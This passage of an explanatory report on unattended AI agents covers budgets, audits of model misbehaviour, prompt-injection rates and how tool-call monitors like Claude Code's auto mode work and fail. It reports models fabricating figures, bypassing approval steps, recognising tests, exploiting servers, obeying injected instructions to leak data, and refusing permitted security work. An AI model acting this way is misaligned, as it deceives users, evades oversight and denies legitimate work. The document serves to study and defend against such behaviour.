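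| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 18.5¢ | 18.9¢ |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 21.6¢ | 23.3¢ |

In every row, the tracker improved the results and slightly raised the cost, so its main benefit is that agents accomplish more within a limit. The largest gain came on coding tasks with a limit of 50 calls, where agents used about 46 on average. An agent that can see the limit has a reason to submit its repair sooner. Without that information, it may still be testing the repair when the harness stops it. The cost per solved task fell from 50 cents to 34.

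Liu and colleagues report that the tracker cut the cost of web research by 31%. That figure compares an agent that had the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool with an ordinary agent that had a limit of 100. Their accuracy was almost the same (12.8% and 12.6%), but the agent with the tracker cost 6.8 cents per question and the ordinary agent cost 9.9 cents. An ordinary agent with a limit of 10 cost only 5.2 cents per question, or about 50 cents per correct answer, compared with 53 cents with the tracker. The saving therefore came from the lower limit, and the tracker made up for the accuracy lost by lowering it.

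Telling an agent that it has plenty of its budget left can also increase spending. Liu and colleagues built a more elaborate system, BATS, that plans around the remaining budget and keeps making new attempts until the calls run out. It answered 24.6% of the hardest web questions, about twice as many as the ordinary agent, but cost around $1.10 per question, compared with 9.9 cents for the ordinary agent.

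In June 2026, Anthropic offered a similar feature on some of its larger models, though not on Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the model receives a countdown of its remaining tokens and adjusts its pace to match. The documentation calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because the model may exceed it to finish an action. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task or stop with a partial result.

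The countdown also doesn't reflect the cost of a run, because it counts each piece of text once, no matter how often the harness resends it. The 100-turn example run adds 200,000 tokens of new text and costs $2.24 on Sonnet 5.5. A run that added the same text in 20 turns, with the same total output, would lower the countdown by the same amount but cost $1.28.

Anthropic recommends combining the countdown with a strict limit on the length of each reply. That limit applies to each request separately, so an agent that keeps taking turns can still run up a large bill.

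### Using estimates with a hard cap

None of these methods can replace a hard cap, because a forecast can be wrong and a model can fail to adjust to a countdown. Forecasts are also a poor basis for reserving money before a call, because that requires a worst-case estimate.

But a company can't learn from a hard cap how much a job should cost. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) shows this with an agent on Claude Sonnet 5 that had to research and write a market report. Avilla deliberately set the cap at 10 cents, and Anthropic's system paused the agent at 12 cents, before it had written any of the report. After Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent finished the job at a total cost of $1.83.

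A company can use records of similar runs to choose a realistic cap, since the agent's own forecast will probably be too low. In the TokenCast replay, a budget of 2.6 times the median run still stopped one run in ten. A company could pause runs at that level for a check and set the hard cap higher.

An updated forecast can help with that check. On turn 60 of the example run, asking Sonnet 5.5 whether it can still finish would cost about 2 cents. A prediction of success means little, because models usually predict success even in runs that fail. An answer that the task is impossible is more reliable, at least for coding, and could justify passing the task to a person or a larger model. Until someone tests early stopping in live runs, using that answer as an alert is safer than ending the run automatically.

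In any run with a cap, an agent that can see its remaining budget can save a partial result before the harness stops it. The company could show a figure slightly below the real cap so that the agent has enough money left to finish its last step.

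## Do smaller models misbehave more when they act alone?

An agent that stays within its budget can still delete a customer's records or send someone false information. Whether a smaller model is more likely to fail in these ways depends on the kind of failure.

An agent makes a mistake when it tries to do the job and gets it wrong, for example by entering the wrong amount on an invoice. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or file, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. For example, an email the agent is summarizing might contain a hidden instruction to forward recent messages to a stranger. An agent can also exceed its permissions without an attacker, as Alibaba's ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency.

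Smaller models usually make more mistakes. They aren't reliably worse at resisting prompt injection, and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted it far better than larger models in some tests. Sonnet 5 exceeded its permissions less than Sonnet 4.6 did, but somewhat more than larger Claude models. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Mistakes that look like results

On Toolathlon, Sonnet 5 fails more office tasks than Opus 4.8. Failures that look like successes are the most troublesome when nobody is watching. Anthropic recorded one while training Sonnet 5. A user asked for the total price of three water heaters from a catalog and wanted only a number in reply. The model had no tool for opening the catalog. In its reasoning, it called the figures "pure speculation", but it answered $8,400 without telling the user that it was a guess.

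Such made-up answers became more common during training, although the finished model hallucinated less than Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's tests. A person might question a suspiciously round price, but nobody has the chance to if an agent copies it straight into a purchase order. The company can reduce this risk by letting the agent answer "not found".

In Adelante's *haiku-4.5 For Customer Support Agents*, Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, ranked near the bottom on 162 simulated customer service cases. It was too accommodating. It sent replacements to customers who demanded them, and reported a delivery when the order had only shipped. Adelante designed the test itself and used another model as the judge, so this is weak evidence about small models in general.

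### How Anthropic audits behavior

To measure misbehavior, Anthropic has one model test another:

1. Anthropic starts with about 1,450 scenario descriptions, mostly written by people. They include attempts at misuse, opportunities to break rules, and routine work.
2. An investigator model acts out each scenario with the model under test. It can write the standing instructions, play the user, invent tool results, and rewind the conversation to try something else.
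3. Some sessions give the tested model a real computer in a sandbox. Some continue recordings of real work in which an agent had behaved recklessly.
4. A judge model scores each session on several dozen kinds of behavior, on a scale that goes up to 10.
5. Each scenario runs twice, making about 2,900 sessions per model, and Anthropic averages the scores.

Sonnet 5 scored better overall than Sonnet 4.6 and somewhat worse than Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos is a tier above Opus, and Anthropic gave only a small number of trusted organizations access to Mythos Preview.

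The averages are useful mainly for comparing models. The judge scores every session on nearly every behavior, so a conversation about personal finance also counts toward the average for political propaganda. And most of the bad behavior appeared only when the investigator pushed for it. A company therefore can't use the scores to estimate how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary work.

Sonnet 5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.6 to ignore explicit limits or take reckless actions, but slightly more likely to follow harmful standing instructions, including instructions to deceive users.

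Sonnet 5 sometimes avoided approval steps, which is the most worrying finding for companies that rely on them. In some sessions it started a subagent to approve its own work, or deleted information although someone had asked it to confirm first. During training, it overwrote a collaborator's code fix without asking, on the grounds that the saved changes weren't "real". Such behavior was rare, but slightly more common than in larger models. An agent told to ask first may still be able to run the delete command, so the harness has to block the command until a person approves it.

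The audit may also overstate how well Sonnet 5 behaves. In about 6% of sessions, the model's reasoning included a remark that it might be in a test, a much higher rate than for earlier models. Anthropic also found evidence that the model's internal activity differs between tests and real use, but has so far seen only modest effects on behavior.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect record on a test that gives the model a chance to commit blackmail, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. But a good score can be less reliable when the model recognizes the test. Anthropic chose not to publish Haiku 4.5's full results on this kind of scenario because the model often recognized it as a test.

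### Prompt injection by setting

Anthropic tested prompt injection separately for coding, controlling a desktop computer and using a web browser. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with the models' reasoning turned on. Safeguards are protections outside the model, such as software that scans incoming text for hidden instructions.

| Setting | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
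|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12.71% | 0.31% | 7.03% | 0.45% |
| Coding, with safeguards | 2.99% | 0.09% | 2.09% | 0.41% |
| Desktop | 12.0% | 2.25% | 7.14% | 0.82% |
| Desktop, with safeguards | 6.21% | 1.46% | 5.11% | 0.46% |
| Browser | 50.7% | 0.93% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| Browser, with safeguards | 1.16% | 0% | 0.08% | 0% |

Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 was harder to trick than Opus 4.8 in all three settings, and than the still more powerful Mythos 5 in two, so larger models aren't always more resistant.

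The coding results probably exaggerate Sonnet 5's lead, because the automated attacker had practiced on earlier models, including Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran a fairer comparison, a one-week contest in which people won prizes for successful attacks without knowing which model they were attacking. Only 0.19% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 and the same share against Opus 4.8, compared with 1.41% against Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 did slightly better than Opus 4.8 on coding and slightly worse when the agent used other software tools.

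A persistent attacker can succeed against an agent even when each attempt is unlikely to work. In the coding test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only about 25 of those 8,000 attempts worked against Sonnet 5, but the attacker still succeeded in 7 scenarios.

Turning off reasoning saves money by reducing output tokens, but it can weaken an agent's defenses. In the desktop test, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 6.04% of the time with reasoning off, compared with 2.25% with it on. In coding and browsing, turning it off made almost no difference. An agent can also be too cautious. Anthropic's staff complained that Sonnet 5 was too quick to suspect prompt injection, and an unattended agent that does this may ignore a legitimate instruction.

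Results from other developers are weak evidence about the effect of model size. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks succeeded 3.08% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but these models also differ from Claude in their training and possibly in their safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly through chat, and more often on those that came through tools and outside content. Sol is the largest GPT-5.6 model, so its results don't show how the much cheaper Luna would do.

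Two outside tests compared small and large Claude models. In Sunglasses' *ANTHROPIC CVP — RUN 3* (2026), Haiku 4.5 handled all 13 simulated attacks safely, and its responses were similar to Opus 4.7's. With so few attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 20%.

The security firm PromptArmor attacked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files. VentureBeat reports that the testers hid an instruction in a document that appeared to teach the agent a skill. The instruction tricked the agent into sending private data out through an Anthropic web address that the sandbox allowed. The attack worked with the smaller Haiku model and with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, because the sandbox let both send data to that address.

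### Better behavior, higher risk

Anthropic rates the risk of serious harm from Sonnet 5's own misaligned actions as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 behaved better than Sonnet 4.6 in the audit, but the audit mostly measures how a model tends to behave, and the risk also depends on what the model can do. A more capable agent can do more damage when it misbehaves, and people are likely to trust it with more.

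Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 adds no significant risk beyond the baseline in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, because Sonnet 5 is much less capable than other models already on sale. In tests, it almost never managed to carry out a harmful task undetected.

Ability also explains why Sonnet 5 is less useful to a hacker than Opus 4.8, even though Opus behaves better. Anthropic gave the models known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked them to build working attacks. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 failed in all 250 attempts. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of its attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. In another test, Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the known software flaws, fewer than Sonnet 4.6 (65.2%) or Opus 4.8 (78.1%). Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks.

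When acting as coding agents, Opus 4.8 refused 95% of malicious requests, Sonnet 5 refused 92%, and Sonnet 4.6 refused 77%. But Sonnet 5 also failed to help with about one in twelve permitted security tasks, such as testing a website for weaknesses. A company that runs such tests overnight may not learn until morning that the agent refused to start.

A model's limited ability is unreliable protection against misuse, because the next model may be more capable. Sonnet 5.5 scored about seven times as high as Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a company can't assume the newer model is as harmless when misused.

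### Size, training or harness?

Training and the harness explain more of these differences than size does. The success rate of browser attacks fell from 50.7% with Sonnet 4.6 to 0.93% with Sonnet 5. Size alone is unlikely to explain that drop, because both models belong to the same tier, and Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were both tricked about 30% of the time.

Later large models have caught up. In another Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

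The harness can matter even more than the model. Safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, which made Opus with safeguards safer in this test than Sonnet 5 without them. Safeguards helped much less in the desktop test, where they stopped less than a third of the attacks that had worked on Opus.

Size may matter more when agents exceed their permissions. A more capable model may be better at working out what its user would object to, which would fit Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 5 in the audit. But the ranking doesn't consistently follow size. Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8, although Mythos is the higher tier, and later found that Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on various measures. None of these comparisons is a clean test, which would give a small and a large model the same training and run them in the same harness.

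The history in an agent's context also affects what it does next. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* (hugobowne) reports that Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time in one test of destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.5. But when testers inserted earlier steps into its history, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of coding sessions. If an unattended agent has already done something destructive, restarting it with a clean context may be safer than letting it continue.

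### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that a small model, working alone, gave false information to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives a detailed account. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

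Late on July 18, 2026, the agent came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website didn't describe a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty.

The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ). The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

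The case involved both a mistake by the model and a gap in the agent's permissions. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The instructions listed forbidden actions, and such a list fails whenever its author forgets one. If the harness had let the agent submit forms only on approved sites, it would have blocked the tip, whatever the model's size.

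Most of the changes that Bot Mutiny describes concern the software around the models. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It moved some public tests offline and stopped running others. It is also moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment, and has built tools that blocked all the reported cases in its own tests. According to Fortune, Anthropic is also changing its training.

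The same report describes more technically skilled misbehavior by Anthropic's most powerful models. Mythos Preview couldn't reach an online university tool it needed, so it exploited a flaw in a script to run its own commands on the university's server. Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic considers all these cases much less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September. In the July incidents, some of its strongest models, including Mythos 5, also gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

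The police tip is therefore poor evidence that small models misbehave more. To compare how often the models misbehave, we would need to know how many runs each one made and what opportunities it had to misbehave.

### One serious error in 100,000 runs

Serious errors, like stuck runs, become routine at a large scale. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in every 100,000 runs, and a company makes 30,000 runs a day:

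30,000 × 365 ÷ 100,000 = 109.5 errors a year

That is about 110 errors a year, or one every three or four days. If the company took 72 days to discover the first one, as Anthropic did with the police tip, the agent would have made about 22 by then.

With 3,000 runs a day on a larger model and the same error rate, the company would have about 11 serious errors a year. If a lower price leads it to make ten times as many runs on a smaller model, that model's error rate has to be one-tenth as high to keep the number of errors the same.

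If each serious error costs $5,000 to fix, errors cost an average of 5 cents per run. The first 40 turns of the example run cost about the same on Haiku 5.5. Rare errors can therefore cost more than the tokens in short, cheap runs.

Ordinary testing can't establish that an agent makes serious errors in fewer than one in 100,000 runs. If a company makes 1,000 test runs and sees no serious errors, it can rule out only rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At 30,000 runs a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 90 errors a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 test runs without an error, equal to ten days of normal operation.

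Published rates of misbehavior can also look low because developers may count replies rather than runs, which contain many replies. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls or started subagents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of the replies it monitored. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each reply carried the same independent risk, about 1% of runs with 100 replies would include at least one of these actions, or 300 out of 30,000 runs a day. This is an upper estimate based on Anthropic's internal use of a much larger model, and many of the actions may have done no harm.

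### Errors that every copy shares

The figure of 110 errors a year is an average, and the errors may not be spread evenly over the year. Agents that share a model and instructions can make the same mistake, or get stuck, at the same time.

Suppose a supplier starts writing the day before the month on its invoices, and the model reads 4/7 as April 7 instead of July 4. An employee might enter a few wrong dates before a colleague noticed. If agents process 1,100 of the supplier's invoices overnight, they could get all of them wrong. If that happened once every ten years, the average would be 110 errors a year, but the company would have to correct 1,100 records at once. It would need a way to stop every agent and a record of what each one had changed.

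Attackers can exploit this similarity. They can buy access to the same model, try thousands of hidden instructions in private and publish only one that works. Suppose 2,000 agents read a page containing a hidden instruction. At Sonnet 5's average rate in the coding test, 0.31%, about six would obey it. If the attacker has found an instruction that works on this model in this harness, most of the 2,000 might obey it, though the model's responses vary.

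Using a second model to check the first can reduce shared errors, particularly if the second comes from another developer. Some will remain because different models often fail on the same tasks, as they did in Bai and colleagues' study.

A company can also introduce a new model or instruction gradually. If it starts with 1% of its 30,000 daily runs and the change causes an error in one run out of 50, it should see about six errors on the first day instead of 600. A trial this small would probably not reveal an error that occurs once in 100,000 runs, because at 300 runs a day it would take almost a year to reach 100,000 runs.

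## How are tool calls monitored, and what does monitoring miss?

Testing can't rule out rare errors, so a company also has to check what its agents do in daily work. Most of these checks concern tool calls, because an agent changes files, sends messages and spends money through its tools.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical risky call. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent listed the branches on a shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a terminal command to delete them. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own computer.

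### One command, six layers

The table shows what six layers of a company's system could do about this command.

| Layer | What it can examine | When it acts | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent's account and the type of action | Before | The server refuses because the account can't delete shared branches |
| Sandbox | The files and connections that the command tries to use | While the command runs | The command can't reach the server |
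| Gateway | Requests that pass through it | Before the request reaches the server | A fixed rule blocks the deletion |
| Model that judges actions | The user's request and the command | Before | The model blocks the command because the request was vague |
| Log | Whatever the company chose to record | Mostly after | Someone can find out which branches are gone |
| Alert | The log | After | Someone learns of the deletion and can restore the branches |

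Permissions are dependable but coarse. An agent that needs to delete its own branches may need an account that can delete everyone's.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs in a sandbox that starts with network access off and limits which files it can touch, and these limits also apply to any program the agent's commands start. Without network access, the agent can't delete the shared branches, but it also can't upload its finished work. If the company opens a connection to the server for uploads, that connection will also carry deletions.

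A gateway can distinguish an upload from a deletion because it examines the request itself. However, a terminal command often connects to a server without going through the gateway.

Fixed rules of this kind ignore what the user asked for. If the user had asked the agent to delete every shared branch whose name begins with "test", the same command might have been correct. A model that receives both the request and the command can distinguish the two cases, though it will sometimes be wrong.

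Alerts usually arrive after the command has finished. That is soon enough to restore a deleted branch if a colleague still has a copy, but too late to recall a customer list the agent has emailed to a stranger. Someone or something also has to read the log, or an error can go unnoticed for weeks, as Haiku 4.5's false police tip did. *Running Codex Safely* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an AI agent at OpenAI that examines the logs of all internal Codex sessions and passes its analysis to human reviewers.

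### Uber's tool gateway

Uber's agents run about 60,000 times a week, and the company has more than 10,000 internal services they might use, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, an account of a talk by two Uber managers. Teams had built hundreds of separate connections between agents and services, and Uber couldn't see which agents were using which data.

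Uber now puts a gateway between the agents and the services. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to models, and works as follows:

1. A language model turns a service's technical definition into a tool description.
2. The team that owns the service chooses which tools to offer and can correct the descriptions.
3. Each change goes through a pull request and a security scan before it takes effect.
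4. When an agent calls a tool that handles sensitive data, the gateway checks the caller's identity by default.
5. The gateway blocks attempts to change data in critical services and logs the calls it lets through.
6. Another program removes personal information from the tool's output.

Tools from outside suppliers face stricter checks. Pelivanovic reports in *Uber Shares What Happens When 1.500 AI Agents Hit Production* that engineers can also fix some of a tool's arguments in advance so that the agent doesn't have to work them out. This makes agents more reliable and can prevent harm. For example, if a support agent's tool for looking up orders always uses the customer number from the current conversation, the agent can't open another customer's orders by mistake, and no model has to check the call.

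Neither account includes how many harmful calls the gateway stopped or let through, so Uber's case shows that the design works at scale but not how much harm it prevents. A ban on changing data also suits only services whose data agents never need to change. An agent that handles refunds has to be able to issue them, so the company needs another way to recognize a wrong refund.

### What a useful log holds

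OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how software records its activity, has conventions for AI agents. The table compares the information an investigator would need if shared branches disappeared with the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as they stood in April 2026.

| Information | In the branch example | Field | Status |
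|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The agent's name and version | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Required when available |
| Person responsible | The engineer who made the request | None specific to agents | Depends on the product |
| Tool | The terminal | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Arguments | The full deletion command | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Off unless the company turns it on |
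| Result | The server's list of deleted branches | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Off unless the company turns it on |
| Cost | Tokens read, written and cached | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and related fields | Recommended |
| Parent agent | The agent that started this one | The record's place under another agent's record | Depends on the harness |

With the default settings, the log would show only that an agent had used the terminal and how long the command took, so deleting the branches would look much the same as listing them. The defaults leave out arguments and results because these can contain sensitive data, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. A company that wants to investigate incidents has to turn on logging of arguments and results beforehand.

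Some products also record who was responsible. Niemi, of the software company Elastic, writes that every event Claude Code exports includes the user's email address and a session number. Claude Code also records whether the user approved a tool call or the software approved it automatically. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the shared conventions have no field for how a call was approved. An investigator who had only the shared fields could tell that the agent deleted the branches, but not whether anyone had authorized it.

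The monitoring company Honeycomb recommends giving each subagent its own name and having the agent that calls it record the handoff. Scripts need similar records, because one tool call can run a script that deletes 500 files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can pass an identifier to each terminal command, so a program that keeps its own records can link them to the agent's call.

The cost fields count only tokens, so a company has to multiply them by current prices and get any other charges from its suppliers.

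The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still labeled them "Development", and had not made an official release by August 21. Field names may therefore change, and an alert that searches for an old name could stop working without producing an error.

### How two deployed monitors work

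In Claude Code's auto mode, a model makes most of the approval decisions that the user would otherwise make. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no check, because the user can review and undo the edits. Terminal commands, web requests and most other actions go to the model, a classifier that allows or blocks each one. Anthropic originally described it as running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

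The classifier first outputs a single yes-or-no token, with a bias toward blocking. If it flags the call, the same model runs again with reasoning, and the second result is final.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. A separate scanner checks tool output for such instructions and warns the agent. In Anthropic's tests, a version of the classifier that also received the explanations and output was worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions.

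OpenAI's Auto-review, for Codex, relies more on the sandbox. According to *Auto-review*, Codex can run any command without review if it stays within the sandbox's limits. When Codex asks to go beyond them, a second Codex agent approves or denies the request. This reviewer receives the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and output, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning.

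*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in the other three.

### How often the monitors are wrong

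| Monitor | Test | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 83% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out | 94.3% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that overstepped the user's request | 90.3% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% |

Auto mode also blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's employees. Auto-review denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, or 0.07% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox. Some of those denials may have been correct, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

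Each company designed its own tests, so the table doesn't show which monitor is better. The 52 real actions are the closest match to the branch deletion, but with so few of them, auto mode's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Synthetic cases are probably clearer than real ones, so OpenAI's monitor probably performs worse in practice than its figures suggest. The 99.3% figure also leaves out destructive deletions and data tampering. Including them lowers the rate to 90.2%, although the researchers considered most of the missed cases minor.

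Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, far more than paid testers did when they had to approve or reject the same commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then attacked auto mode's classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code and servers it was protecting, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%.

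Auto mode has also prevented serious damage inside Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to end programs across about 2,000 pods (the units in which servers run software) and to make deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection through a browser. The test shows little about the monitor in Claude's auto mode, because the attacks almost always failed without it. Only about two of 2,160 attacks (0.09%) succeeded when the three Claude models ran without auto mode, and none of 720 succeeded against any of the models with it. The test is more informative about Auto-review, which reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. That means it stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked,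 well below the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI has since released a new version.

A monitor can do much worse on unfamiliar cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the others. The account is secondhand and the scenarios were deliberately difficult, but the gap is large enough that a company should measure a monitor's errors on its own agents' calls before relying on a published rate.

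### When harmful calls are rare

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, and ten of them are harmful. This is a realistic volume for a large company, since Uber's 60,000 weekly runs would produce about 860,000 calls a day if each run made 100. The company's monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

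Fewer than 1% of the alerts are for harmful calls, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of all calls correctly. This is the base-rate problem. Harmless calls so outnumber harmful ones that even a tiny error rate among them produces most of the alerts.

Catching every harmful call would add only one true alert and would not reduce the 1,000 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false alerts. At auto mode's published error rates, the company would get about eight true alerts a day and 4,000 false ones.

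In Anthropic's tests, a second check by the classifier removed about 95% of the false alarms and still flagged about 89% of the harmful actions that the first check had caught. At those rates, a second check would reduce the nine true alerts and 1,000 false ones to eight and 47, so about one alert in seven would be real. The improvement might be smaller in practice, because a monitor with few false alarms has probably already ruled out the easy cases.

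The burden of a false alarm depends on whether a person or the agent handles it. If an employee spends five minutes on each, 1,000 false alarms a day would take 83 hours. Auto mode and Auto-review return the reason for a block to the agent, which then tries a safer approach. At about 2 cents a turn on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1,000 unnecessary retries cost about $20. In OpenAI's example, the agent still had to ask the user about three actions in every 10,000, which would mean 300 questions a day at this company.

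False blocks can also accumulate within a run. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and the errors are independent, a run with 100 calls has a 33% chance of at least one false block. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but if harmful calls are rare, many of those blocks were probably mistakes.

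Repeated blocks may mean an agent is stuck or pursuing something it shouldn't. Auto mode therefore asks the user to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is available. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

### What model-based monitoring costs

Suppose each turn of the 100-turn example run includes one tool call, and the monitor runs on Sonnet 5.5 with caching. The monitor has 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each tool call adds 200 tokens to its input. It outputs one token per call and, as in auto mode, initially flags 8.5% of calls. It then uses 500 more tokens to reason about each flagged call.

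The table compares this with other ways of checking the same run. Seven of the calls are risky, about the same share as needed review in OpenAI's example, and the monitor reasons about each one. The final review uses 1,000 output tokens.

| What the monitor checks | Cost per run | Share of a Sonnet 5.5 run ($2.24) | Share of a Haiku 5.5 run ($0.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call, without tool results | $0.27 | 12% | 39% |
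| Every call, with tool results | $1.69 | 75% | 248% |
| Seven risky calls, without tool results | $0.11 | 5% | 15% |
| The whole run afterward, without tool results | $0.06 | 3% | 9% |
| The whole run afterward, with tool results | $0.42 | 19% | 62% |

Checking seven calls costs about 40% as much as checking all 100, because the monitor has to process the history at least once in either case. Leaving out tool results saves much more than checking fewer calls. Anthropic leaves them out for security and accuracy, but this also makes checking every call affordable.

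A company can reduce the cost further by running the monitor on Haiku 5.5. Checking every call without tool results would then cost about 2 cents, or 3% of the cost of the Haiku run itself. Haiku costs five times as much per token once the context passes 100,000 tokens, which happens in the run but not in the monitor, which reads at most about 25,000 tokens at a time. However, Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at identifying risks and what the user wanted, so a company that uses a small model for the work may still need a larger one to check it.

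With 10,000 runs a day, checking all 1,000,000 calls on Sonnet would cost about $2,700. If the monitor catches nine harmful calls, that is about $300 each. This is good value if a harmful call costs $5,000 to repair, but not if it deletes a branch that someone can restore in ten minutes. Some customers don't pay for the monitor, because in August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on several subscription plans for the classifier's tokens.

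Checking a run after it finishes costs the least but can't prevent mistakes during it. It suits work that a company can undo, such as edits to a draft, while payments and deletions need a check before they happen.

### Private data in logs

Tool calls can contain customers' addresses, medical details and passwords. A detailed log copies this information to another place where someone could steal or misuse it.

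OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data store the content separately and put only a reference to it in the log. Engineers can then see how long a call took and how many tokens it used, but only investigators can open the content.

Removing personal information from logs, as Uber does, reduces the risk but can hide evidence. If the log shows that an agent emailed "[name removed]", an investigator can't tell whether the right person received the message. A company can instead replace each name with a code that stays the same throughout the log. The investigator can then check that the recipient matches the customer in the request without learning who the customer is.

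The logs that identify who asked for a deletion can also reveal what an employee worked on all day and how long each task took. Employees who expect managers to read these logs may avoid the monitored tools, and the company would then be unable to monitor some of its agents.

A monitoring model receives private data too. If it comes from a different provider than the agent's model, the company has to send the same data to a second provider. Leaving tool results out of the input keeps most customer records away from the monitor, though the tool calls may still contain some.

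### Harm made of harmless steps

Suppose an agent exports a customer list to a spreadsheet, saves it in a project folder, and later gives a supplier access to the folder. A monitor that checks each call separately could approve all three because each may be routine, even though together they give the supplier every customer's details.

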